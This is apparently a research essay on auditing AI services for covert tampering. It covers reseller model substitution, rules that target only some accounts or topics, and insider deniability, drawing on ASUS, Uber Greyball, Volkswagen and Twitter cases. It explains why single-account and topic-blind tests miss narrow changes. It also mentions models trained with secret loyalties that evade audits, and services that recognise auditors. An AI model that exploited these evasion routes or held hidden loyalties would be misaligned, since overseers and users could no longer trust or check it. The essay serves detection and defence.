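Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can't run their own copy of the model, so the tests for such models compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one. Miao and colleagues ask five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare how often each choice appears. An audit costs less than five cents on the four models they priced.

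*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model about facts so obscure that the model only just knows them or reliably gives the same wrong answer. Other models tend to answer differently. Across 16 models, the test caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement came from the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials. When only some requests went to the substitute, that share had to reach 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models, for the test to catch it 95% of the time. The test flagged seven of 28 sampled endpoints at six resellers, and six of the seven were advertised as Claude. The researchers add that finding the cause would take further evidence.

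These tests assume that nobody has altered the official service. If an insider changed it for everybody, the reference answers would reflect the change, and an honest reseller's answers would match them. To detect the change, a tester would have to compare the official service's current answers with its earlier ones.

### Sampling requests and sampling accounts

In the experiments on partial substitution, the service in effect randomly chooses which requests to alter, regardless of who sends them. Fang and colleagues sent questions in groups, and the random choice applied to a whole group. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, 10% substitution means that each request has a one-in-ten chance of going to the other model, so a tester who sends 200 requests from one account will get about 20 altered answers. Her requests are a fair sample of the whole service because the choice doesn't depend on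 the sender.

The provider could instead alter every request from 10% of accounts. If all accounts are equally active, this is still 10% of traffic, but the tester gets either 200 altered answers or none. If she gets none, she is comparing the unaltered service with itself, so the power of any test she uses is no higher than its false-alarm rate.

If a change affects a share f of accounts and the tester's account is effectively a random one, the chance that her test flags the service is fβ + (1 − f)α. Here β is the power against a change that applies to every request she sends, and α is the false-alarm rate. Suppose β is 1 and α is 5%:

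| Share of accounts affected | Chance that the test flags the service |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| 10% | 14.5% |
| 1% | 5.95% |
| 500 in 100 million | 5.0005% |

API-TAIL's power against 10% substitution was 0.99 in the median combination when the substituted requests were picked at random. If the change were instead concentrated in 10% of accounts, a test this good, run from a single account, would flag the service about one time in seven, and almost a third of those flags would come from accounts that the change didn't touch. Sending more requests from an unaffected account would not help, because none of its answers are altered.

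The researchers are aware of this problem, but none of their experiments measured what happens when a change applies only to certain accounts. Fang and colleagues list the user's account as one factor that might determine where a request goes, and Miao and colleagues mention the customer's service tier. Both warn that the share of altered answers in an audit may differ from the share in ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues define substitution so that it can depend on the prompt or on a user's earlier requests, but their experiments use a fixed share.

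#### Why testing many accounts creates false alarms

A tester can use more accounts. By the 3/f rule, she needs about 300 to look for a change that affects 1% of accounts, and she has to test each one. On average, three of them would be affected. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 15 of the other 297 would be flagged, so most of her alarms would be false even though the service had been altered.

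She could require stronger evidence before flagging an account. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 300 accounts to about 5%, she would need a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.017% per account, and more requests to keep the same power. She would need fewer requests overall if she instead retested each flagged account with fresh ones. If the two rounds were independent, on average fewer than one of the 15 false alarms would recur, while the affected accounts would probably fail again.

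Retesting removes only the alarms caused by chance. Differences caused by legitimate experiments and customer settings would appear again, so the tester would know that some accounts get different answers but would still need the company to explain why.

### Rules that depend on the topic

A test can miss a change that applies to the tester's account. Suppose a serving-layer rule alters only answers about a certain airline. The letter "x" and most of the one-token prompts that B3IT uses have nothing to do with airlines, so the balance between possible outputs on those prompts stays the same.

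Log-probability tracking can use an arbitrary prompt because fine-tuning a model on one subject usually alters weights that it uses for every subject, so its answers on other subjects also shift slightly. A rule in the serving layer doesn't have this side effect, because a request that doesn't meet the rule's condition passes through the same software to the same model as before. The tests that are most sensitive to small changes in a model are therefore poorly suited to finding a narrow rule in the software around it.

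Ordinary prompts, such as API-TAIL's mixture of real conversations, programming tasks and mathematics, don't solve the problem either. If one request in 1,000 concerns the airline, a batch of 200 has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a single altered answer is far below a threshold of five or more outliers.

A tester who suspects the airline has a much better chance of detecting the change. She can ask 200 questions about it, and if the rule applies to all of them, it will affect her whole batch. API-TAIL might not be the best test for this, because it looks for a minority of outliers and its temperature step might absorb part of a shift that affected every answer. A direct comparison with her own copy of the model might work better. The altered answers must also differ enough for a test to detect, and a faint preference for one airline could consist of sentences that the unaltered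 model might easily have written.

In 2026, researchers trained models with narrow hidden loyalties and found that auditors did better when they knew whose interests to look for, though detection remained low overall.

An auditor with no particular suspicion can test a list of likely beneficiaries. At API-TAIL's highest recorded price, sending 200 requests about each name on a list of 200 companies, politicians and governments would cost about $32. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about ten names would be flagged by chance, and she could test those again. Choosing the names is a bigger obstacle than the money, because the list has to include the right one. If the rule also depends on the account, she has to send the requests from an affected account, which is easiest for customers testing their own accounts.

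## Studies that compare what different accounts receive

Testing from one account can't detect a change that applies only to other accounts. Researchers therefore send the same query from many accounts at the same time and compare the results. They developed most of these methods for search engines, advertising and online shops, and some now use them on chatbots. The methods work well when the differences follow a broad attribute such as location, but poorly when a rule targets only a few accounts.

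### Measuring noise with identical accounts

Two people who get different answers can't tell from that alone whether the service has been altered, because an unaltered service's answers also vary. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by adding a control account to each experiment. It was set up identically to one of the other accounts and ran the same searches at the same time. Any difference between those two accounts had to be noise, so only differences beyond that level counted as personalisation.

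Suppose twin accounts get different answers to 20% of questions, while an account in France and one in Germany get different answers to 32%. The extra 12 percentage points are the estimated effect of the country. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance with 30 questions, but with 300 it would do so less than once in a thousand trials.

The researchers, who first presented the work in 2013, also removed avoidable noise. All accounts searched at the same time from neighbouring network addresses, and sent their searches to the same address at the search company. On Google, one search could also affect the next. Someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing retailer "urban outfitters" got results about its shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers waited eleven between searches. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations pose a similar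 problem, which waiting may not solve.

To measure what real people received, the researchers recruited 200 Google users, who each ran 80 searches. Their software also ran each search from two fresh accounts. On average, 11.7% of the users' results differed because of personalisation, after allowing for differences between the two fresh accounts. For 100 Bing users, the figure was 15.8%.

The researchers then created accounts that differed in a single attribute and had them run 120 searches a day for 30 days. Of the attributes they tested, including age, gender, browser and search history, only login status and the apparent location of the user's network address had a measurable effect. They warn that their method can find personalisation but can't prove its absence, since they may not have tried the right attribute or search. The measurements are from 2012 and 2013, so the method is more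 useful now than the results.

The researchers rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and nine received search results meant for Britain. They think a faulty database had listed those machines in the wrong country. Someone who saw only the results might have suspected a secret experiment, so a difference like this needs further investigation.

### Finding out which attribute matters

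Testing hundreds of attributes one at a time is slow. *Sunlight* (Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to test many at once. The researchers wrote more than 300 emails on subjects such as cars, religion and illness, and gave each one a 20% chance of being placed in each of 119 Gmail accounts. They then recorded the adverts Gmail showed to every account for 33 days. Because chance decided which account got which email, an advert that appeared mainly in accounts with a certain email was probably shown because of that email.

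They used some of the accounts to guess which emails triggered an advert and the rest to test the guess. Suppose an advert appears in ten of the test accounts, and eight of those contain an email about debt. If the advert and the email were unrelated, only about two of the ten would contain such an email on average, and the chance of eight or more would be about one in 13,000.

This would be strong evidence if the researchers had tested only one advert. If they had tested 4,000, there would be about a 27% chance of at least one such coincidence. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests, and compared two ways of doing so:

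- The Holm-Bonferroni method limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. With 4,000 tests, the strongest result would have to be less likely than one in 80,000 to arise by chance. Eight accounts out of ten would not be enough, but nine would.
- The Benjamini-Yekutieli method, which they recommend by default, allows some false findings but keeps their expected share of all findings to 5%. It is less strict, so it misses fewer real cases.

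The researchers classified 2,890 of the 19,543 Gmail adverts (15%) as targeted. Some of these were targeted at emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money trouble, although Google said on a help page that it did not target adverts on such information. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had intended this, since an algorithm might have learned to do it from earlier clicks. In a second experiment, on adverts across the web, they classified 931 of 19,807 as targeted.

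Lecuyer and colleagues also checked their method on Amazon and YouTube, which tell users why they see certain recommendations. All the targeting the method reported there was real, but because its standard of evidence was strict, it found only about half of what existed.

They also assumed that the services were not trying to defeat the test. That assumption may be reasonable for an advertising network, but an insider who wants to keep a change secret has an obvious reason to try.

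### Shoppers who compared prices

Studies can also use volunteers instead of artificial accounts. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), produced with the non-profit Consumer Reports, tested whether the American grocery service Instacart showed everyone the same prices. In September 2025, volunteers in a group session put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their online baskets and sent in screenshots. The study ran five such tests, each for a different shop. The researchers received data from 437 people but analysed only 193 entries after discarding incomplete or incorrect ones.

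Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. Among those items, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13% and reached 23%. At a Safeway supermarket in Seattle, the same basket cost between $114.34 and $123.93.

The study had no twin accounts to measure noise, but the pattern of prices largely made up for this. At a Target store in Saint Paul, nearly all shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Random glitches would be unlikely to give several strangers the same list of prices. Chatbots word their answers differently each time, so a similar study of a chatbot would need twin accounts.

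The researchers found no meaningful link between price and volunteers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart, though they did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests. Instacart said it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal data, which fits these results. With 193 volunteers, the study could still have missed a small effect.

Comparison worked well because the price groups were large. For one box of crackers in Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw the lowest price, 8% and 22% saw two prices in between, and 62% saw the highest. Two randomly chosen shoppers would therefore have seen different prices 55% of the time. No shopper could have discovered this alone, because each saw only one plausible price. Instacart told retailers in its marketing that shoppers did not know they were in an experiment. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much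 shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company announced on 22 December that it was ending the programme, after the study had caused alarm.

The study would probably have missed a price aimed at a few people. Tests averaged 39 usable participants per shop, so a test had a 95% chance of including someone from a given group only if that group made up at least 7% of shoppers. Even if a targeted person had taken part, the researchers might not have recognised her. They defined a price group as two or more people with identical prices, and 3% of the Saint Paul shoppers fitted no group. A person singled out for a different price would have been among these ungrouped shoppers, along with anyone whose prices were unusual for a harmless reason.

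### Chatbot answers in different places

The most thorough of the recent chatbot studies, *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), examines how answers vary with location. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's model, 300 questions on subjects such as plumbers, taxes and robot vacuum cleaners. For ChatGPT, they stated one of 19 cities in the request, as an app might do for its user. For both services, they also sent requests with no stated location through network connections in Canada, New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They sent every request twice to measure random variation, and collected 31,200 answers.

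The researchers compared the websites that the answers cited. The overlap between two answers is the number of sites both cite divided by the number at least one cites. The effect of location is the average overlap between identical requests minus the average overlap between requests from different places. If the average overlap were 0.40 for identical requests and 0.26 for requests from two cities, the effect would be 0.14. An effect of zero means that location made no difference beyond noise.

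| Comparison | Questions asking for something "near me" | Other questions that depend on the place | Questions that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, two US cities stated | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, cities in two countries stated | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, connections in two countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, connections in two countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT used the stated city and ignored the network connection. Gemini ignored the stated city and responded only to the country of the connection, so connections in New York and Los Angeles produced no measurable difference. Its sources changed between countries even for questions such as which robot vacuum is best.

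An auditor who varies the wrong detail can miss a real difference in what users receive. Chen and Koudas first gave Gemini coordinates, which had no effect. Had they stopped there, they might have concluded that Gemini gives the same answers everywhere. They could avoid this mistake because location had only two obvious ways to reach the service. Someone looking for a covert change has to guess which of many details about a user might matter.

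When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT for something nearby, two identical requests had only 23% of the recommended names in common, and requests from two different cities had 4% in common. Without repeating identical requests, an observer would have attributed much of the ordinary variation to location.

The study tested mostly small models through the companies' developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently. The researchers also tried a larger ChatGPT model on 60 of the questions, and it responded to location at least as strongly.

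#### Differences that come from the model itself

A model may change its answer simply because it has information about the user. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a user's location along with unrelated requests, such as one for the plot of an action film. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the location in 12.5% of its answers when the system prompt contained it, in 17.2% when the user's message did, and in 24.4% when both did. As controls, they also ran the requests with no location and with the location marked "Unknown".

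Two accounts may get different answers even if nobody has written a rule to treat them differently, because the software only has to tell the model where each user is. Outsiders usually can't determine which part of a service causes a difference. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a study of seven models in several languages, notes that providers may add instructions or filters that customers can't see, so its conclusions apply to the service as users receive it and not to the model's weights alone.

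All three chatbot studies varied something the researchers controlled, such as a stated city, a connection or a language. Hannák and colleagues compared the accounts of real customers for search, but none of the chatbot studies did this.

### How users test a suspicion together

Users sometimes organise a comparison without a researcher. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases and examines four in depth. It describes four phases: somebody notices a problem, they tell others, the group proposes and tests explanations, and ideally the company fixes the problem, though many cases end before this last phase.

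The clearest success concerned Twitter in September 2020. A user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic preview showed only the user. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Others tried their own pictures, including one with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter, which had said that it tested the preview software for bias before using it, agreed to rely on it less.

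These users could correct one another because they were all testing the same software. An unexpected result from any picture was evidence about their shared explanation. Users did not always take up a report, though. In January 2019, a user had pointed out that the software had cropped out the heads of two women but not those of two men. Hardly anyone joined in, and Shen and colleagues could not establish why.

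Two cases about online reviews show what happens when users can't communicate or can't repeat each other's tests. In the first, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category on Booking.com found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this, but guests had no way to talk to each other on the site, so they tested it separately and described it in their hotel reviews. The case got little publicity, but Booking.com eventually changed its scoring.

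On Yelp, another review site, business owners could compare their experiences on a forum, but one owner could not repeat another's experience because her business had different reviews and a different history with Yelp's sales staff. Many owners suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. Others thought the software filtered out reviewers with few friends, no profile picture or very short reviews. The dispute attracted a lot of publicity and many lawsuits, but nobody proved the claim about advertising and the lawsuits failed.

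*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), a later study of four cases on Twitter, cites research on such "folk theories", users' informal explanations of what a system does. These theories are harder to rule out when a change affects only some people. Suppose that three members of a forum get odd answers and the group looks for something they have in common. If the group considers 50 characteristics that each apply to half of all users, all three will share about six by chance. The group can rule out most of these by checking whether unaffected members share them too. But unaffected members have little reason to stay in the discussion, and some will already have said that there is no problem.

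Couples and colleagues can serve as rough paired accounts. One of the 15 cases began when the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson found that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. The difference was a good reason to ask questions, but it could not establish the cause, because the spouses differed in many ways and there was no second, identical applicant to show how much limits normally varied.

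*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that users often detect harmful behaviour that expert-led audits miss. Users try a service in more situations than a team of testers would think of. This wider use helps most when the problem depends on what people ask rather than on who they are.

### Rules that single out a few accounts

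An account-comparison study can show that a service treats people differently by country, language or some other attribute that researchers can give to an account or find among volunteers. It is poorly suited to finding a rule that applies only to a short list of named accounts. Researchers can create an account with the same age, country and history as a target, but the rule won't apply to the copy because it isn't on the list.

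Recruiting real users helps only if the sample includes a target. If a change affected one account in 1,000, a study would need about 3,000 volunteers for a 95% chance of including a target, by the 3/f rule. If it affected one in 10,000, a study with 200 participants, like the one of Google users, would have a 2% chance of including anyone affected. Even then, the change could be hard to see in the average, which would rise by at most half a percentage point if a rule had altered every one of that person's results. To find targeted changes, researchers therefore have to examine unusual individuals as well as averages, and deal with the false alarms this produces.

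Business customers are even harder for outsiders to include in these studies. A bank's staff, for example, ask its assistant about clients and deals, so the bank can't simply hand over the answers they get, and its contract may forbid sharing them.

A bank that already asks its assistant harmless standard questions every week could send the same questions at the same time from two new accounts outside the bank, much as Hannák and colleagues did with their volunteers. The main difficulty is that the bank's own settings also change the answers, so the outside accounts would need the same settings under a different customer's name. The bank might need the provider's help to set this up. Alternatively, several banks with similar settings could ask the same questions and compare results without revealing anything about their clients. But if a rule affected only answers about a confidential deal,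 the harmless questions would not reveal it.

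## What precise targeting costs an insider in reach and deniability

A change that applies to only a few chosen accounts is hard to find through crowds of users, statistical tests or account comparisons. But it also has drawbacks for an insider, because it reaches fewer people and the rule that selects the accounts records whom he was targeting. Four cases from other kinds of software show how these drawbacks arise, though none involved a lone employee. Hackers appear to have attacked ASUS, and several insiders took part at Uber, Volkswagen and Twitter. The cases are therefore better evidence of how targeting comes to light than of what one insider would do.

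### ASUS: about 600 computers among perhaps a million

Most computers made by ASUS come with a program called Live Update, which downloads new software. Between June and November 2018, attackers used it to distribute tampered updates that carried ASUS's genuine digital signature, which computers use to check that a program comes from its maker. Kaspersky, the security company that discovered the attack, reported in its announcement *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) that more than 57,000 of its customers had installed a tampered version, and estimated that the total might exceed a million.

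The attackers wanted only a few of these computers. Each tampered copy contained a list of network hardware addresses, which identify individual computers, and continued the attack only on a computer whose address was on the list. Kaspersky recovered more than 600 addresses and warned that copies it had not seen might contain others. If a million computers received the update, about one in 1,700 was a target.

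On all the other computers, the code ran without doing anything an owner would notice. In a longer report, Kaspersky describes two complaints on Reddit that may have concerned the attack. In June 2018, a user posted a screenshot of a suspicious update notice. Some of those who replied submitted a file for a virus check, but the file was apparently the ordinary update program rather than the update it had received. In September, another user described a similar notice, and ASUS's American account suggested that he scan for viruses.

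Kaspersky's researchers discovered the tampering on 29 January 2019, seven months after the first complaint and two months after the attack had ended. ASUS gave them an archive of its update programs from 2018 onwards, but none of the files was infected, so someone who had checked only those copies would have missed the tampering.

The list was strong evidence of intent, so nobody could plausibly call the targeting a bug. Axios' *"Operation Shadowhammer" hacker group invades ASUS computers* (2019) pointed out that the attackers must have known in advance which systems they most wanted. Kaspersky found 14 versions of the list, with eight to 307 entries, and some computers appeared on every version. Where many machines shared an address, the attackers had added a second address to avoid hitting the wrong computer.

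People could also use the list to find out whether they were targets. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from the computer security team of the EU institutions, mentions a Kaspersky tool for this purpose. The list did not reveal who wrote it. Kaspersky saw links to an earlier attack by a group that Microsoft calls BARIUM, but said precise attribution was not available.

Researchers could study the list because the ASUS attackers had sent copies of it to a huge number of computers. A rule in an AI company's serving layer stays on the company's own machines, so outsiders would see only its effects. They could therefore probably learn less about a targeted change to an AI service than researchers learned in the ASUS case.

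### Greyball: 17 accounts in Portland

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits, and city inspectors posed as passengers to gather evidence against it. Uber used a tool called Greyball to tag accounts it believed belonged to officials. The New York Times' *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017) reports that the app showed tagged people cars that did not exist, or no cars at all, and that drivers who accepted their requests soon cancelled.

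The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which the bureau identified as belonging to government officials. Between 5 and 19 December, Uber denied 29 ride requests from three of the 17 people. According to the Portland Mercury, 26 of those requests came from a single account. The tags stayed in place until April 2015, when Uber received permission to operate.

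One official had evidence on the first day. In a sworn statement for the city's lawsuit against Uber, a specialist at the bureau described booking four rides within half an hour on 5 December and having drivers cancel all four. If drivers normally cancelled one ride in ten, four cancellations in a row would happen by chance once in 10,000 attempts. The official had good reason to rule out bad luck, but not other causes, such as drivers being nervous about working illegally.

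The city learned the cause more than two years later, in March 2017, when the New York Times published an account based on interviews with four current and former Uber employees and documents they provided. The bureau then asked other transport regulators whether they had suspected anything similar. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected it, and four said they had evidence, although one of the four had only anecdotes. The survey question described Greyball, so some of these suspicions may have formed after the article appeared.

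Uber said that the programme denied rides to people who violated its terms of service, including people who wanted to attack drivers, competitors, and opponents who worked with officials on "stings". The New York Times' sources confirmed that the tool had grown partly out of efforts to protect drivers from violence, but the Portland list fits the purpose of evading officials much better. Even if half of the accounts that Uber had reason to tag had belonged to officials, a list of 17 would have included 16 or more officials only about once in 7,300 times. In April 2017, Uber admitted to the city that it had used Greyball there.

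Proof of intent brought little penalty. Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software* (2017) reported that Uber declined to give the city the Greyball software or its instructions for using it. A city commissioner sought a subpoena, but Fortune (2017) reported that the city ended its inquiry without fining Uber.

### Volkswagen: every driver except the testers

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

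This reverses the usual form of targeting, because the harmful behaviour reached every driver and the rule singled out the official testers for good behaviour. Hundreds of thousands of owners were exposed, some for more than six years, but people can't see how much nitrogen oxide a car emits. If nobody can perceive a change, its noticing rate is close to zero however many people it reaches.

*EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator (CARB), credits researchers at West Virginia University and the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation with raising the questions that led to the discovery of the violations. They had found that emissions on the road differed from those in the official test. Volkswagen at first denied using software to create this difference but admitted it in September 2015, according to the Los Angeles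 Times (2017).

Volkswagen's high emissions on the road could have had many causes, but the software's rule for detecting emissions tests was much harder to explain away. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulator's notice, which said the software checked conditions including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. These "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* adds that Volkswagen admitted to a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests.

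Volkswagen faced far heavier consequences than Uber. In *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the US Department of Justice announced the penalties and the indictment of six executives and employees. The department later reported that the company was also convicted of obstruction of justice for destroying documents about the scheme.

An AI service that recognised an auditor's account could mislead her in the same way. After 2015, Portland's inspectors partly addressed this problem by comparing drivers they booked through the app, where a company could recognise the inspectors, with drivers they walked up to at the airport. The results were similar, which was some evidence that the deception had not continued, although the bureau noted that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

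### Twitter: one man's posts in everybody's feed

In February 2023, Twitter (now X) made a change that nearly everyone could see. A Super Bowl post by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner and chief executive, had received about 9.1 million views, compared with nearly 29 million for a post by President Biden. *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, a Platformer newsletter article based on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk demanded a fix and that roughly 80 people worked on it overnight. By Monday afternoon, the software was multiplying the ranking score of his posts by 1,000.

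Users noticed the same day, when some found a dozen or more of his posts and replies in their feeds. By the time Platformer published its explanation on Tuesday, the company had reduced the multiplier but not removed it.

On Friday, Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* (Mollman, 2023) also quotes him saying that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as original posts. The reporters stood by their account. Users could see the posts but not the code, so they could not settle the dispute themselves.

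The change was global, but by Platformer's account it still contained a name. Staff called it a "power user multiplier", which sounds like a general feature, yet it applied only to Musk. A rule can therefore reveal intent through the person it benefits as well as the people it targets. An insider who alters every user's answers doesn't have to list his targets, but he may still have to specify whose interests the answers should serve.

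### How much reach narrowing costs

If every user matters equally to an insider, narrowing a change from 100 million people to 40 loses almost all of its reach. Someone who wanted to shift public opinion would gain very little from such a narrow change. Narrowing preserves reach only if each of the 40 matters to the insider, on average, at least 2.5 million times as much as an ordinary user. This can happen when a few officials control a decision that matters more to the insider than the choices of millions of consumers.

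Suppose an insider secretly owns part of an insurance company and makes an assistant slightly favour it. The table compares a change that affects every user for a year with one that affects only the officials choosing an insurer for a ministry. All the figures are invented.

| | All users | One ministry |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100 million | 40 |
| Purchases they decide on | 1 million policies | 1 contract |
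| Value of each purchase | $50 | $100 million |
| Chance that the change alters a purchase | 1% | 2% |
| Average value diverted | $500,000 | $2 million |

The narrow change diverts four times as much on average as the global one, but it has a 98% chance of diverting nothing. The global change would produce a fairly steady return. If the contract were worth $10 million, the global change would divert two and a half times as much on average.

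The two changes also have to last for different lengths of time. The global change takes a year to divert $500,000, so if users exposed it after a week, it would have diverted only about $9,600. The narrow change has to last only until the ministry makes its decision. A company that assesses its risks by counting affected users would therefore underrate the narrow change.

Uber's use of Greyball in Portland shows that targeting a few people can have a large effect. By denying rides to three officials, Uber made it harder for the city to gather evidence against its whole business there. The benefit was brief, because the city sued anyway and Uber suspended its service there on 21 December. Much of a target list can also be wasted, as 14 of the 17 people Uber tagged had no ride request denied. An insider at an AI company could likewise target the wrong officials, or target accounts that the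 right officials seldom use.

People who matter more may also be more likely to notice. At the illustrative noticing rate of one in a million a day, forty people would produce one useful report about every 70 years. But that rate assumes that only one user in a thousand asks about the affected subject on a given day. Officials preparing an insurance contract might ask about insurance every working day. With the other assumptions unchanged, each official's rate would then rise to one in a thousand, and the forty of them would produce a report about every 25 working days. They would also compare the assistant's advice with the insurers' bids, which a casual user would probably never read.

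### Explaining away a complaint

Until someone finds the targeting rule, narrow scope mostly increases an insider's deniability because it keeps the evidence weak. The two ASUS users had little evidence beyond a strange notice, and the official in Portland could describe cancelled rides but not explain them. A person who gets one odd answer from a chatbot has even less evidence.

A narrow change is deniable largely because it rarely produces more than one report. Suppose the odds are 1 to 10,000 that someone has tampered with a bank's service, and that tampering makes a certain kind of strange answer ten times as likely. One such answer raises the odds to 1 to 1,000, so dismissing the complaint would usually be correct. Three independent answers of this kind raise the odds to 1 to 10, which would justify an investigation.

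A global change produces many reports, so the company can't easily dismiss them all as chance, but it can still attribute them to a bug, a new version or a policy. These explanations are often true, because most known changes to AI services that alarmed users were accidents or deliberate product decisions.

But a broad change also lets many people test an explanation. If a bug had made replies more prominent on Twitter, for example, users should have seen more replies from everyone they followed, not only Musk. They could check this in their own feeds and compare with other people. Outsiders can't check the explanation when a company tells a single customer that a temporary glitch caused her problem.

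### Explaining away the rule

Once somebody finds the rule, a narrow scope makes it harder for the insider to offer an innocent explanation. A rule that applies to a country of 50 million people could serve many purposes, including compliance with local law, but very few purposes could explain a rule that applies to forty people who are negotiating the same contract.

An insider might say the forty accounts were part of a random experiment. Suppose that 200 of a service's 100 million users are working on a certain merger. A random sample of forty accounts has about a one in 12,500 chance of including any of them, and about a one in 300 million chance of including two or more. If several of them are among the forty, a random experiment is not a credible explanation.

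An investigator has to be careful with this argument, because she can find a suspicious link in almost any list if she looks long enough. If she checks 1,000 different groups of 200 people, a random list has about an 8% chance of including a member of at least one, but only about a 1 in 300,000 chance of including two or more members of the same group. One suspicious name therefore proves little unless others on the list share the same narrow connection, which would be hard to explain by chance.

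Companies have legitimate reasons to keep lists of names, such as staff who test new features, customers who have asked for early access and accounts that have broken the rules. Greyball belonged to a programme that targeted rule-breaking accounts, and Uber's legal team had approved it. An insider could claim a similar purpose for his own list, but other people can check the claim. If he says a customer requested a special setting, the company can ask the customer. If he says the accounts had broken the rules, there should be a record of what they did.

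A policy is also a better excuse for a company than for an employee acting alone. Greyball was Uber's policy, so the company could defend it as one. An employee who made an unauthorised change and claimed to be following a policy would need somebody else to confirm that the policy existed. An executive who can authorise his own changes is in a stronger position, but he would still have to explain why nobody told the people affected.

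Compiling the list of targets creates further evidence. Uber's staff used location data, payment details and social media profiles to identify officials. An insider at an AI company would need to know which accounts belonged to his targets. If that information is in a customer database he does not need for his job, looking it up may leave a record, and few colleagues would have had both the access and a reason to look. Limiting a change to a whole tenant needs less of this work, because the serving layer already identifies the tenant.

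A target list can show that someone meant to target the people on it without showing who made the change, so an insider may still be able to deny responsibility. Kaspersky could read the ASUS list but could not say for certain who had written it. xAI said employees had edited Grok's instructions, but outsiders could not check this.

### Colleagues, reviewers and records

Precise targeting doesn't always help an insider, because it reduces the number of users who might notice a change but not the number of colleagues who know about it. A rule for forty accounts is also as easy to discover through review or logs as a rule for everyone.

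Suppose each colleague who knows about a change has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. With two colleagues, the chance that at least one exposes it within three years is about 6%. With 50, it is about 78%. Neither figure depends on how many users the change affects.

An executive can order dozens of people to make a change, but each of them is then a potential witness. At least 50 people at Uber knew about Greyball, and some of them doubted that it was ethical or legal. The four who spoke to the New York Times did so anonymously because they feared retaliation. Platformer's sources spoke within two days even though, according to one of its reporters, Musk had threatened in December to sue employees who leaked.

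These two cases don't show that targeting usually requires dozens of people, or how many an insider would need to alter an AI service for a single customer. Employees could expose the schemes only because they knew about them, so a change known to one person would never come to light this way. Uber also needed many participants because it was running Greyball in more than a dozen countries, while at Twitter an impatient owner called in everyone available.

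The targeted cases suggest who is likely to expose a narrow change. Employees revealed Greyball, a security company found the ASUS attack, and university researchers raised the first questions about Volkswagen. Some people affected by Greyball and the ASUS attack had noticed something, but none had established the cause. A buyer worried about targeting should therefore value a provider's protection for employees who report wrongdoing, as well as good channels for customer complaints.

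### How far writers on secret loyalties worry about insider access

Writers on secret loyalties consider access to a deployed model a serious weakness, although they have mostly not examined how narrow targeting affects detection. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies don't reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt. If so, it argues, this is probably the easiest way to create a secretly loyal AI, because the replacement would not have gone through the company's audits. Forethought calls this purely a security problem that better machine-learning methods can't solve.

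Forethought published that judgement in January 2026 in a rough research note and said it was less confident than usual in its conclusions. The judgement concerns the replacement of a whole model, but a company that can't prevent that may also have trouble preventing a smaller change to the software around the model.

Forethought has reservations about how urgent the danger is. It thinks the attacks it describes could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, however, reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that evade such audits. The two claims about audits may be compatible if the loyalties that evade them are narrow.

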